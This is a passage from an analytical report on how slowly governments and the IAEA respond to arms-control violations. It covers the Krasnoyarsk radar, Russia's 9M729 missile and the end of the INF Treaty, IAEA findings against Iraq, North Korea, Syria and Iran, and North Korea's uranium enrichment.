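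Paul Nitze thought the delay mattered, even though his standard of military significance might seem to excuse a radar like this one. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987), he told the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov that the limits on radars existed to give early warning of a breakout, and that this warning was being lost. Waiting for the radar to operate would defeat the limits' purpose. Powell agreed that five years of construction had substantially reduced American warning time, and added that no number of inspections could change that. If the Soviet Union had later decided to build a national defence, it would already have finished much of the slowest part.

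The construction dates support this argument. If the congressmen were right that at least two years of work remained in September 1987, the radar could have been ready as early as September 1989, the month of Gorbachev's promise. It was still unfinished then because he had chosen to stop construction. A single radar would not have been a national defence, but completing it would have left the United States less time to respond if the Soviet Union had gone on to build the rest.

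Another worry was that responding patiently to violations would lead violators to expect patience. Koch and colleagues conclude that deterrence failed because the Soviet government did not expect a strong response, and it had some reason not to. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* that the Carter administration had settled earlier disputes "by accepting what has been done in violation of the treaties". In December 1987, in the fifth year of the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the United States accused the Soviet Union of moving parts of a missile defence system to a prohibited site at Gomel.

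The Soviet government approved the Krasnoyarsk site in 1979, so the slow response after 1983 cannot have encouraged that decision and could only have influenced later violations. The Soviet Union went six years without a penalty aimed at the radar, then lost most of what it had spent on it. That outcome might discourage a government planning a project of the same length, but not one that expected to finish and use a forbidden weapon within six years.

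## Russia's 9M729 missile, 2008 to 2019

A dispute under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 lasted even longer than the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, which are harder to hide than a launcher on a truck. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

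The treaty also allowed both sides to test long-range sea-launched and air-launched missiles from land. The launcher had to be fixed in place, be used only for tests and look different from a combat launcher.

For 13 years each country could inspect the other's missile bases, storage sites and some of its factories. The inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date. After that, each side could monitor the other only with its own satellites and other remote sensors. Extending the inspections might not have prevented the later dispute. Podvig and Woolf point out that the inspections were meant to confirm the destruction of existing missiles and could not establish what a new missile could do.

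### Two kinds of test

In a November 2018 briefing, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how Russia had used the testing exemption. He said Russia had probably begun developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, by the mid-2000s. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one.

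Each kind of flight looked legal by itself. A long flight from a fixed launcher could be a test of a naval missile, and a short flight from a truck could be a test of a legal short-range missile. Russia was also developing legal cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it had counted on this as cover. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could be launched from a truck and fly to a forbidden range.

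The short flights did not make the missile legal, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. A cruise missile can come down with most of its fuel unused. The treaty banned a whole type of missile if any one of that type had a forbidden range. The United States accepted that the 9M729 had never flown more than 500 kilometres from its mobile launcher, so its case depended on showing that the missile in the long flights was also a 9M729.

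### Dating the response

The United States knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a new cruise missile, so detection dates from that year, though American officials did not yet know that Russia meant to base the missile on land. The table shows the time from each possible starting point to the first costly response and to the end of the treaty.

| Event | Date | Months to first measures | Months to end of treaty |
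|---|---|---|---|
| Development begins (start) | Probably by the mid-2000s | About 150 | About 170 |
| The United States observes tests (detection) | 2008 | 107–119 | 127–139 |
| Officials who judge the tests a violation brief Congress (judgement, at the latest) | Late 2011 | About 73 | About 93 |
| The United States confronts Russia (private charge) | May 2013 | 55 | 75 |
| The State Department publishes the accusation (public charge) | July 2014 | 40 | 60 |
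| The treaty's commission meets | November 2016 | 13 | 33 |
| Russia deploys the missile | December 2016 | 12 | 32 |
| The United States names the missile | November 2017 | 0 | 20 |
| The United States announces economic and military measures (first costly response) | December 2017 | 0 | 20 |
| The United States declares a material breach | December 2018 | – | 8 |
| The treaty ends | 2 August 2019 | – | 0 |

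The first measures came 40 months after the public charge but nine or ten years after detection. The starting point matters much more here than for the Krasnoyarsk radar, because the public charge came about six years after detection, compared with six months for the radar.

Russia deployed the missile eight or nine years after the first tests that the United States observed, which left an unusually long time to respond, but the first measures still came a year after the deployment. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed the deployment to Congress in March 2017. This was months before the date given by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which places the first deployment in late 2017 and would make the measures almost simultaneous with it.

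### Where the years went

The response was delayed at first because the tests were ambiguous. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in 2015 that Russia could have been testing a legal naval or air-launched missile, and that the United States learned only later in the series that this one was ground-launched. Two Republican senators suspected another reason and asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, a treaty on long-range weapons that the Senate was considering in 2010. The Congressional Research Service thinks it more likely that analysts needed data from many launches. The need for data explains the wait until 2011 better than it explains the further year and a half before anyone confronted Russia.

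Even then, the United States withheld much of its evidence. By 2017 it had given Russia the internal name of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Podvig and Woolf think Russia could almost certainly tell which missile this was. But the United States did not name the missile until 29 November 2017, when Christopher Ford, a White House official, did so in a speech (CSIS, *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*). It publicly explained the two kinds of test a year later. By 2019 it had still not shown Russia or the public its evidence that both kinds used the same missile.

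This secrecy was meant to protect the methods the United States had used to detect the violation. Coats said that Russia kept demanding more information in order to learn them. Thomas Moore, a former Republican adviser on arms control in the Senate, described the resulting problem soon after the public charge, in War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*. A country can do little more than assert that a violation exists if its only evidence is too sensitive to share and the treaty offers no other way to obtain evidence.

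Secrecy also made denial easier. Russia admitted that the missile existed only after Ford had named it, four and a half years after the first private accusation. Naming it in 2013 might have saved much of that time, but it probably would not have ended the dispute, because once Russia admitted the missile existed, it argued that the missile's range was legal.

The two countries also made little use of the treaty's own forum, the Special Verification Commission. Either side could call a meeting that the other had to attend, but the United States did not call one until October 2016, when the commission had not met since 2000. Podvig and Woolf think talking elsewhere for so long made a constructive discussion harder. They add that the Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit a violation, even an inadvertent one, before discussing how to correct it. Russian leaders would not admit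 to a violation they said nobody had properly described to them. Unlike in the Krasnoyarsk case, the two sides never agreed on the basic facts. Still, the commission's meetings in November 2016 and December 2017 achieved nothing, so an earlier one might not have helped either.

Some of the delay was deliberate, because the Obama administration wanted to save the treaty. In December 2015 Gottemoeller argued that diplomacy was working, since Russia knew its programme had been exposed and had not deployed the missile. Russia deployed it a year later. Coats dates the completion of the flight tests to 2015, so the missile may not have been ready when Gottemoeller spoke. The Trump administration then spent most of 2017 reviewing its policy.

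Persuading allies also took time. American officials briefed a NATO committee in January 2014, and that September NATO leaders urged Russia to comply without saying that it had broken the treaty. In October 2018, NATO's Secretary General still said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment". NATO's foreign ministers firmly concluded that Russia had violated the treaty on 4 December 2018, almost five years after the first briefing and six weeks after President Trump had announced that the United States would leave. NATO's unity could still help to assign blame, but little time was left to save the treaty.

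### Russia's answer

Russia always denied breaking the treaty. After the United States named the 9M729, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said it was an upgraded missile for Iskander-M, a short-range system, and had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range in September 2017. According to Podvig and Woolf, Russia apparently maintained that the long flights from a fixed launcher were of a different missile. In January 2019 Russia showed the 9M729's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, and said the missile was slightly longer than a legal model only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away, and the Americans argued that looking at a canister would not show how far the missile could fly.

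Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty. It objected to the United States using intermediate-range rockets as targets in missile defence tests, and argued that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States answered that the targets had never carried weapons and that drones, unlike missiles, return and fly again. Russia had raised both complaints by 2001, so it did not invent them to deflect attention from the 9M729.

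Russia's third complaint concerned the American missile defence site in Romania, which began operating in 2016 with a land-based version of the Navy's MK-41 launcher. On ships, the MK-41 can also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, whose range the treaty forbade on land. The United States said that the Romanian launchers lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. The Congressional Research Service finds the Russian objection somewhat logical but inconsistent with the treaty's definitions, which covered only launchers for ground-launched missiles. It adds that doing more to reassure Russia might have helped the United States.

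At talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that the missile could not fly to a forbidden range, if the United States demonstrated that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting infrastructure. Andrea Thompson, who led the American side, said that inspecting the missile would not confirm its range. A demonstration flight would not have confirmed it either, because Russia could have cut the flight short. But the refusal left Russia's concern about the launchers in Romania unresolved.

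### The missile stayed and the treaty went

In December 2017 the Trump administration took mild measures. It began research, within the treaty's limits, on a new American ground-launched missile, and announced economic measures against organisations involved in making the 9M729. It promised to drop both if Russia complied. In October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, citing Russia and also China, which had never joined and was free to build such missiles.

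On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty and gave it 60 days to comply. When the time ran out, the United States gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own participation on the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. This last stage ran to schedule because it had deadlines and the United States could complete it without Russian cooperation.

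Russia kept the missile, so the response lag has not ended. American intelligence sources reported in late 2018 that Russia had four battalions with nearly 100 missiles, including spares. Coats thought that Russia had wanted to keep the United States constrained while it quietly built its own force, so the American withdrawal from the treaty arguably denied Russia part of its benefit. But the withdrawal came more than ten years after detection. It was only what Iklé called restoration, with no added penalty, and it also removed the legal ban on the missile that Russia had already deployed.

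### Would faster or firmer action have worked?

James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, argued against a quick withdrawal from the treaty in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2014). The United States already had intermediate-range missiles on ships and aircraft, whereas Russia had complained about the treaty for years and would probably deploy its new missile once free to do so. Acton wanted the United States to improve Eastern Europe's ability to detect and intercept cruise missiles. He proposed announcing that the United States would test radar-carrying airships in an allied country there if Russia did not return to compliance in about six months.

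Acton's plan could work even if Russia did not change its mind. If defences could reliably stop the missiles, Russia would lose much of the benefit of having them. His timetable would have allowed the test to start from early 2015, almost two years before Russia deployed the missile. Nobody knows whether the defences would have been good enough, and Acton made their permanent deployment conditional on successful tests.

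Moore wanted a firmer response, though he opposed leaving the treaty at that point. He recalled that Reagan had deployed new missiles in Europe before the Soviet Union agreed to ban them. That pressure worked, but it took eight years. NATO decided on the deployment in 1979, the first missiles arrived in 1983 and the treaty followed in 1987. Several European governments also had to accept the missiles despite huge protests. In June 2019 NATO's defence ministers said they had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

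Some members of Congress wanted to move faster. In 2014 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that called the violation a material breach. The final law left the phrase out, and Pompeo did not adopt it until four years later. In October 2016, about two months before Russia deployed the missile, two Republican committee chairmen called for economic sanctions and military measures.

Much depends on how badly Russia wanted the INF Treaty. Robert Gates, the former US defence secretary, recalled that in 2007 his Russian counterpart, Sergei Ivanov, told him Russia wanted to leave it to deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. Moore thought Moscow had probably wanted the ABM Treaty more than Washington did, but doubted that Moscow wanted the INF Treaty at all. In 1989 the Soviet Union had stood to lose START, but no comparable agreement was close in 2014, when relations were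 collapsing over Ukraine.

On the other hand, Russia could have left the treaty with six months' notice, but it cheated for years instead. Acton thought Russia feared the diplomatic consequences of withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service suggests it may have hoped to delay an American response until it had finished the missile. Earlier exposure would have made that plan harder to carry out, especially before the flight tests ended in 2015. But Russia still deployed the missile more than two years after the United States publicly accused it of a violation. A faster response would probably have been more likely to get defences ready in time than to persuade Russia to give up the missile.

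### After the treaty

In 2019 President Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin also offered mutual inspections (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). Russia would let inspectors check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for access to the American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. The United States said in early 2022 that it was willing to discuss new limits and transparency measures, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine.

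The United States meanwhile built its own ground-launched missiles. In 2024 it sent the Typhon, a mobile system that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, to the Philippines for exercises. The Typhon uses a variant of the MK-41 launcher, which shows that the MK-41 can fire cruise missiles from land with the right equipment, but not that the launchers in Romania could.

Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate and shorter range missiles* (2025), the Foreign Ministry blamed Western steps that would create "destabilising missile capabilities" near Russia. Ukrainian officials told Reuters, in *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), that Russia fired the 9M729 at Ukraine twice in 2022 and 23 times between 21 August and the end of October 2025. Pavel Podvig,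 in a post quoted in The War Zone's *Russia’s Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025), took the timing as a sign that the moratorium had been real. The moratorium may have restrained Russia's use of the missile, but it did not remove the battalions already in place.

The attacks also produced strong public evidence against Russia's denial. Ukrainian prosecutors said a missile fired on 5 October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometres, well over twice the range Russia had claimed, before it hit a house near Lviv and killed five people. Reuters' *Images suggest Russia deployed 9M729 in Ukraine* (2026) reported that specialists who examined photographs of debris from several attacks thought it very likely came from the 9M729, though Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken. This evidence emerged more than eleven years after the United States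 made its charge public.

Russia fired at least four more 9M729s on 17 February 2026, according to a Ukrainian law enforcement source. Bossi (2026), in *Ukraine*, reported apparent 9M729 wreckage after strikes on Kyiv in late May. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimated that year that Russia still had four 9M729 battalions, with 16 launchers and about 30 nuclear warheads, but the Bulletin could not rule out more.

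## IAEA noncompliance findings and referrals to the Security Council

In the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile, each government judged the other, and no outside body could rule on who was right. In nuclear safeguards cases, the IAEA's Board of Governors can make that ruling and refer the case to the Security Council. The Board has made seven findings of non-compliance against six states since 1991. The dates of its decisions are public, so the later stages of these cases are fairly easy to time.

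### How a case reaches the Council

A case usually begins when inspectors find something that doesn't match what a state has declared. Such mismatches are common, and most have ordinary causes, such as broken equipment. According to Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, inspectors first ask the plant's operator to explain, and the Agency's safeguards department may then take the matter up with the government. The head of that department gives the Director General a monthly list of open problems and decides which to raise as possible violations.

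Even this early stage involves judgement. The Agency normally treats missing material as a discrepancy only if it exceeds 100 grams, and inspectors in North Korea at first found a gap of 60 grams. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, thought they should tell the Director General anyway, because North Korea had been evasive and probably had more undeclared material. The staff agreed only after considerable debate.

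The Director General usually approaches the government concerned privately first, which gives it a chance to correct the problem without embarrassment. If that fails, the Director General reports to the Board, sometimes orally before putting anything in writing. Agency experts brief the members, and the Director General can gauge how they would receive a stronger conclusion. In 2003 the Agency's staff decided they no longer had to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports, which left that judgement to the Board.

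The Board meets about every three months and can call extra meetings. It almost always asks for more information first. It then has to make a formal finding, call on the state to correct the problem, and report the case to the Security Council. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* notes that the Board can take these steps together or one after another.

No rule sets a deadline for the Board to find non-compliance or report it to the Security Council. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, while under the standard safeguards agreement it "may" report a state if the Agency cannot rule out diversion. Read literally, "may" gives the Board a choice. Carlson, who studied the record of the negotiations, thinks the drafters only wanted to let the Board report a state without proof of diversion. On this reading, a Board that has found non-compliance still has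 to report it. But the agreement also requires the Board to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it, which gives members who want to wait a legal reason to do so.

The lack of a definition of non-compliance allows further delay. The Agency's 2001 glossary describes it as a violation of a safeguards agreement, which Findlay calls circular. Governments have avoided a more exact definition, partly because it might one day be used against them. Findlay nevertheless opposes making the process automatic, because most hard cases are ambiguous and he thinks the Board needs room to look for diplomatic solutions.

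Referral doesn't oblige the Security Council to act. The Council can ignore the case, issue a statement, pass a nonbinding or binding resolution, impose sanctions or authorise force. The Board and the inspectors keep working on the case in the meantime.

### The seven findings

The intervals in the table start at the first known observation by the Agency or a foreign government, or at the state's own disclosure if that brought the matter to the Agency.

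| Case | Detection | Finding | Referral | First binding resolution after referral | Months, detection to finding | Months, finding to referral | Months, referral to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | June 1991 | 18 July 1991 | Same day | August 1991 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Romania | Spring 1992 | June 1992 | Same month | None | Up to 3 | 0 | – |
| North Korea (plutonium) | Summer 1992 | 1 April 1993 | Same day | October 2006 | 7–10 | 0 | 162 |
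| Libya | December 2003 | 10 March 2004 | Same day | None | 3 | 0 | – |
| Iran, first case | August 2002 | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 | July 2006 | 37 | 4 | 6 |
| Syria | Spring 2007 | 9 June 2011 | Same day | None | About 50 | 0 | – |
| Iran, second case | 2019 | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026 | None so far | 65–77 | 15 | – |

The three fastest findings concerned states that could not or did not want to resist. Iraq had just lost a war, and in April 1991 the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons programme. The Council assigned verification to the Director General personally because the United States worried that Iraq and its friends on the Board would obstruct the work. That June, inspectors saw Iraqis trucking away uranium enrichment equipment, and the Board found Iraq in noncompliance within weeks. Romania's new government reported a secret plutonium experiment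 carried out under the dictator it had overthrown. Libya had announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes, and the Board reported the country's noncompliance to the Council for information only.

Two other states broke their safeguards agreements without being found in non-compliance. In August 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers, some of it to 77 per cent, and had once separated a little plutonium. Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and experiments. Carlson says the Board thought both sets of breaches very serious but did not make a finding of non-compliance. He blames the failures on poor training, weak regulators and a bad safeguards culture. The quantities were tiny and both governments cooperated, and it probably also helped that both were friendly with the United States. The Board dealt with the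 South Korean case in about three months.

### North Korea's plutonium, 1992 to 1994

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 but did not let inspectors verify its nuclear material until May 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Within months, the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that there had been several operations over several years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs also showed two apparent waste sites that might settle whether it had.

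In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of these sites, using a power the Agency has hardly ever used. The Board backed him and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, by 28 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions, and reported the finding to the Council the same day.

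This is the only time the Board has ruled against a resisting, undefeated state within a year of detection. Good physical evidence helped, as did the treaty's three-month notice period for withdrawal, which gave governments a deadline.

China had voted against the Board's decision and could veto anything stronger, so the Council's resolution of 11 May only called on North Korea to meet its obligations. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but still refused the special inspection. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium it had already made. The Board cut off most technical assistance in June, and North Korea left the Agency three days later.

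The United States settled the immediate crisis by negotiating directly with North Korea, which agreed in October 1994 to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze came about 27 months after detection and lasted eight years. It stopped new plutonium production, but the Agency never established how much earlier plutonium North Korea had kept. The Council imposed no binding measures until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

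### Syria's finding, four years after the strike

In April 2008, the United States told the IAEA about a Syrian reactor at Al Kibar that Israel had already destroyed. Inspectors visited the site that June and found uranium particles that Syria could not convincingly explain. Syria then refused to let them return or visit other sites.

The Agency could have demanded a special inspection in Syria, but after its last such demand, North Korea had given notice that it would leave the NPT. The Agency instead kept asking Syria to cooperate. In May 2011 Director General Yukiya Amano concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and the Board found Syria in noncompliance two weeks later.

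Carlson argues that a state's refusal to cooperate is enough for a noncompliance finding, even without proof of diversion. By this standard, the Board could have made its finding in 2009. The delay did little direct harm because Syria no longer had the reactor, but a government with a working facility could also delay a finding by refusing to cooperate.

The IAEA Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to refer Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council discussed it once and took no action.

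### Iran, 2002 to 2006

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz, which turned out to be for enriching uranium. The unfinished plant itself broke no rule, because the arrangements that then applied to Iran required it to submit a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

Iran's violations came to light in 2003, after inspectors visited Natanz and began to ask where the technology came from. Iran had secretly imported uranium from China in 1991 and tested centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran. In June 2003 Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported that Iran had failed to meet its obligations, and in November he described concealment going back 18 years. Even counting from June 2003, the noncompliance finding took more than two years.

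The United States wanted to send Iran's case to the Security Council at once. Britain, France and Germany chose to negotiate, using the threat of referral as their main means of pressure. In October 2003 they persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections during the talks. In November the Board "strongly deplored" Iran's breaches without calling them non-compliance. The suspension began to break down during 2004, and the three governments negotiated a stricter one in Paris that November.

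The talks broke down in August 2005, when Iran rejected a European offer and resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges enrich. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, including those of Russia and China, but left the timing and content of its report to the Security Council for later. In January 2006 Iran broke the Agency's seals at Natanz to restart enrichment work. On 4 February the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions, and this time Russia and China voted in favour.

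The Council issued a non-binding statement in March and ordered Iran in July to stop enriching uranium. The first sanctions came on 23 December 2006, in Resolution 1737, 52 months after the exposure of Natanz. They restricted trade connected with Iran's nuclear and missile work and froze the assets of some people and organisations. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that the committee overseeing these sanctions has to report every 90 days.

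### Did the waiting help?

Europe's talks with Iran had some success. Iran enriched almost no uranium between October 2003 and January 2006, and until February 2006 it let inspectors visit more places, at shorter notice, than its basic agreement required. Delaying the referral probably also helped win Russia's and China's support. If the Board had referred Iran in 2003, the Security Council might have done nothing, as it had for years about North Korea.

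Iran also used the time to work on its conversion plant in Isfahan. Hassan Rouhani, its chief negotiator, said in a speech published in 2005 that Iran had installed equipment there during the talks. He said Iran had agreed to suspend work only in areas where it had no technical problems, which left it free to finish the plant. When Iran resumed enrichment in 2006, it had a large supply of uranium gas ready.

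As feared, Iran ended the wider inspections within days of the referral, and in April 2006 it announced that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors. The threat of referral may therefore have been more useful than referral itself. But the threat would eventually have stopped working if the Board had kept postponing referral, and Iran was already testing how far it could go in 2004.

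Sanctions did not end the matter quickly either. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions on Iran's programme, four of which added sanctions. Iran kept installing centrifuges, and the total rose from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 before the 2015 deal, which took effect in January 2016. If the deal counts as an effective response, the response lag from August 2002 to January 2016 was 161 months. The deal's limits held in full for only about three and a half years, so the lag could also be considered open.

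### Iran again, 2019 to 2026

The second case began in 2019, when inspectors found uranium traces at a site Iran had never declared, and later at others. Western officials suspect the traces are left over from a weapons programme Iran ran until 2003, according to AP's *Nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says its nuclear work is entirely peaceful. The Agency spent more than five years asking for credible explanations, and the Board passed several resolutions urging Iran to cooperate.

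On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. As in 2005, it left the timing of the referral open. A senior Western diplomat quoted in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran* explained that Western governments were "not closing the door to diplomacy" while the United States and Iran were negotiating. The diplomat expected a special Board meeting to refer the case that summer if Iran did not cooperate.

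Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the referral took 15 months instead of a few weeks. Iran suspended its cooperation with the Agency after the strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the two sides agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on a way to resume inspections, but Iran took no steps to carry out the agreement and then declared it void. That November the Board asked the Director General to send reports on Iran to the Security Council as well, so the Council was receiving them ten months before the referral.

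The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the Board passed another resolution (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). The Board regretted that Iran had done nothing in 12 months to remedy its non-compliance, but still promised only to "stand ready" to address the timing of a report. It did not refer Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026.

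This delay seems to have achieved much less than the one before 2006. The Board held back partly to protect the talks and the inspections, but both collapsed within weeks of the finding. It is impossible to say what the delay might have achieved without the bombing. An earlier referral might not have achieved much either, because the old UN sanctions came back into force in September 2025 through the snapback procedure of the 2015 deal. By the time the Board referred the case, the Council had few obvious measures left to add.

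Russia and China say that the restored sanctions have no legal basis. For a record eight months, the dispute kept the Council from agreeing on who would chair its committees (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). On 17 September, eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to keep the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions for another year. The vote was 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (Euronews, 2026, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*). Russia said that the Council had finished considering the Iranian nuclear question in October 2025, when the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal expired (Anadolu, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

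The Council discussed the Board's referral on 27 October. Director General Rafael Grossi asked Iran to cooperate "without any further delay", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but the Council has not ordered anything new since.

Nearly all safeguards work in Iran ended with the attack of February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the Board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's ambassador to the Agency said in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Western governments respond by citing Grossi's statement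 that no technical obstacle remains. Iran's president has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

The Agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

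### Why Boards wait for more votes than they need

Iran is the only state for which the Board has separated a noncompliance finding from the referral to the Security Council, and it did so both times it found Iran in noncompliance. Each time, Western governments were negotiating with Iran or hoped to be. Negotiations don't explain the other long delay, over Syria, or why the Board hesitates even when it has the simple majority it needs.

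The Board prefers to act by consensus. Findlay notes that the majorities for its noncompliance findings shrank steadily between 1991 and 2011, and he takes this as evidence that the Board was becoming more political. Majorities have since grown, from 17 votes against Syria in 2011 to 19 for the finding against Iran in 2025 and 23 for Iran's referral in 2026. The larger majorities did not make the Security Council more likely to act.

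How Russia and China vote on the Board matters more than the total number of votes in favor. All five permanent members of the Council also sit on the Board, so their votes there are an early sign of whether any of them would veto a resolution. Of the four cases in which the state resisted, only Iran's first went to the Council with both Russian and Chinese support, and only that referral led to a binding resolution within a year. China opposed the referral of North Korea, and both countries opposed the referrals of Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2026. Delaying a referral to gain support can therefore make sense if Russia or China might change its mind. In the second Iranian case neither did, and their position was already clear in June 2025.

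### How far seven findings can be trusted

In the cases where the state resisted, the time from detection to finding rose from less than a year in 1993 to more than five in 2025. Four cases are too few to show that the Board is getting slower, and the evidence also differed between them. Inspectors in North Korea had fresh samples that contradicted the country's declaration, whereas in the second Iranian case they were trying to reconstruct work that had probably ended 16 years before they found the first traces.

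The set also omits most of the problems that the Agency resolves quickly, because those seldom lead to a finding. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the Agency could no longer verify that fuel from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan remained in peaceful use. Neither country had broken its agreement. Both accepted additional safeguards under political pressure, and according to Findlay, the Director General was able to report significant progress nine months later. Including such cases would lower the average delay but add little information about governments determined to keep a weapons programme.

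The Iraqi case is misleading in the other direction. The Board took about a month to rule, but Iraq had been secretly working on enrichment for most of a decade, partly at a site that the Agency inspected regularly. The response was fast because foreign inspectors, backed by the threat of force, were already in the country as a result of the war over Kuwait.

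## North Korea's enrichment programme and the Security Council's votes

The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea froze the North's plutonium production at Yongbyon but did not mention uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. It did, however, require North Korea to keep taking steps to carry out a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had promised not to enrich uranium. Koch and colleagues therefore count secret enrichment as a violation of both agreements.

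### Six weeks from accusation to penalty

At the end of the 1990s the United States learned that North Korea was trying to buy equipment that could be used for enrichment. The response lag starts then, even though Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, told Arms Control Today that the information was "sketchy" as to whether North Korea was actively pursuing a programme (*Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program*).

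In June 2002 an American intelligence estimate commented only briefly on a suspected North Korean research project. A month later the United States found that North Korea had sharply increased its purchases of centrifuge parts, and by September American analysts had concluded that it had begun a programme to enrich uranium.

The Bush administration then moved quickly. According to Harrison's *Did North Korea Cheat?*, American officials confronted North Korea with the accusation on 4 October. On 14 November, 41 days later, the United States and its allies suspended fuel oil deliveries under the Agreed Framework.

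| Event | Date | Months from private charge |
|---|---|---|
| The United States obtains the first clues (detection) | End of the 1990s | About −40 |
| American analysts conclude that a production programme exists (judgement) | September 2002 | −1 |
| The United States confronts North Korea in Pyongyang (private charge) | 4 October 2002 | 0 |
| The United States announces the accusation (public charge) | 16 October 2002 | 0 |
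| The United States and its allies suspend oil deliveries (first costly response) | 14 November 2002 | 1 |
| North Korea orders inspectors out | December 2002 | 3 |
| North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT | 10 January 2003 | 3 |
| The IAEA's Board refers the case to the Security Council | 12 February 2003 | 4 |
| The Council passes its first resolution since the referral | July 2006 | 45 |
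| North Korea tests a nuclear weapon | 9 October 2006 | 48 |
| North Korea shows a centrifuge plant to American visitors | 12 November 2010 | 97 |

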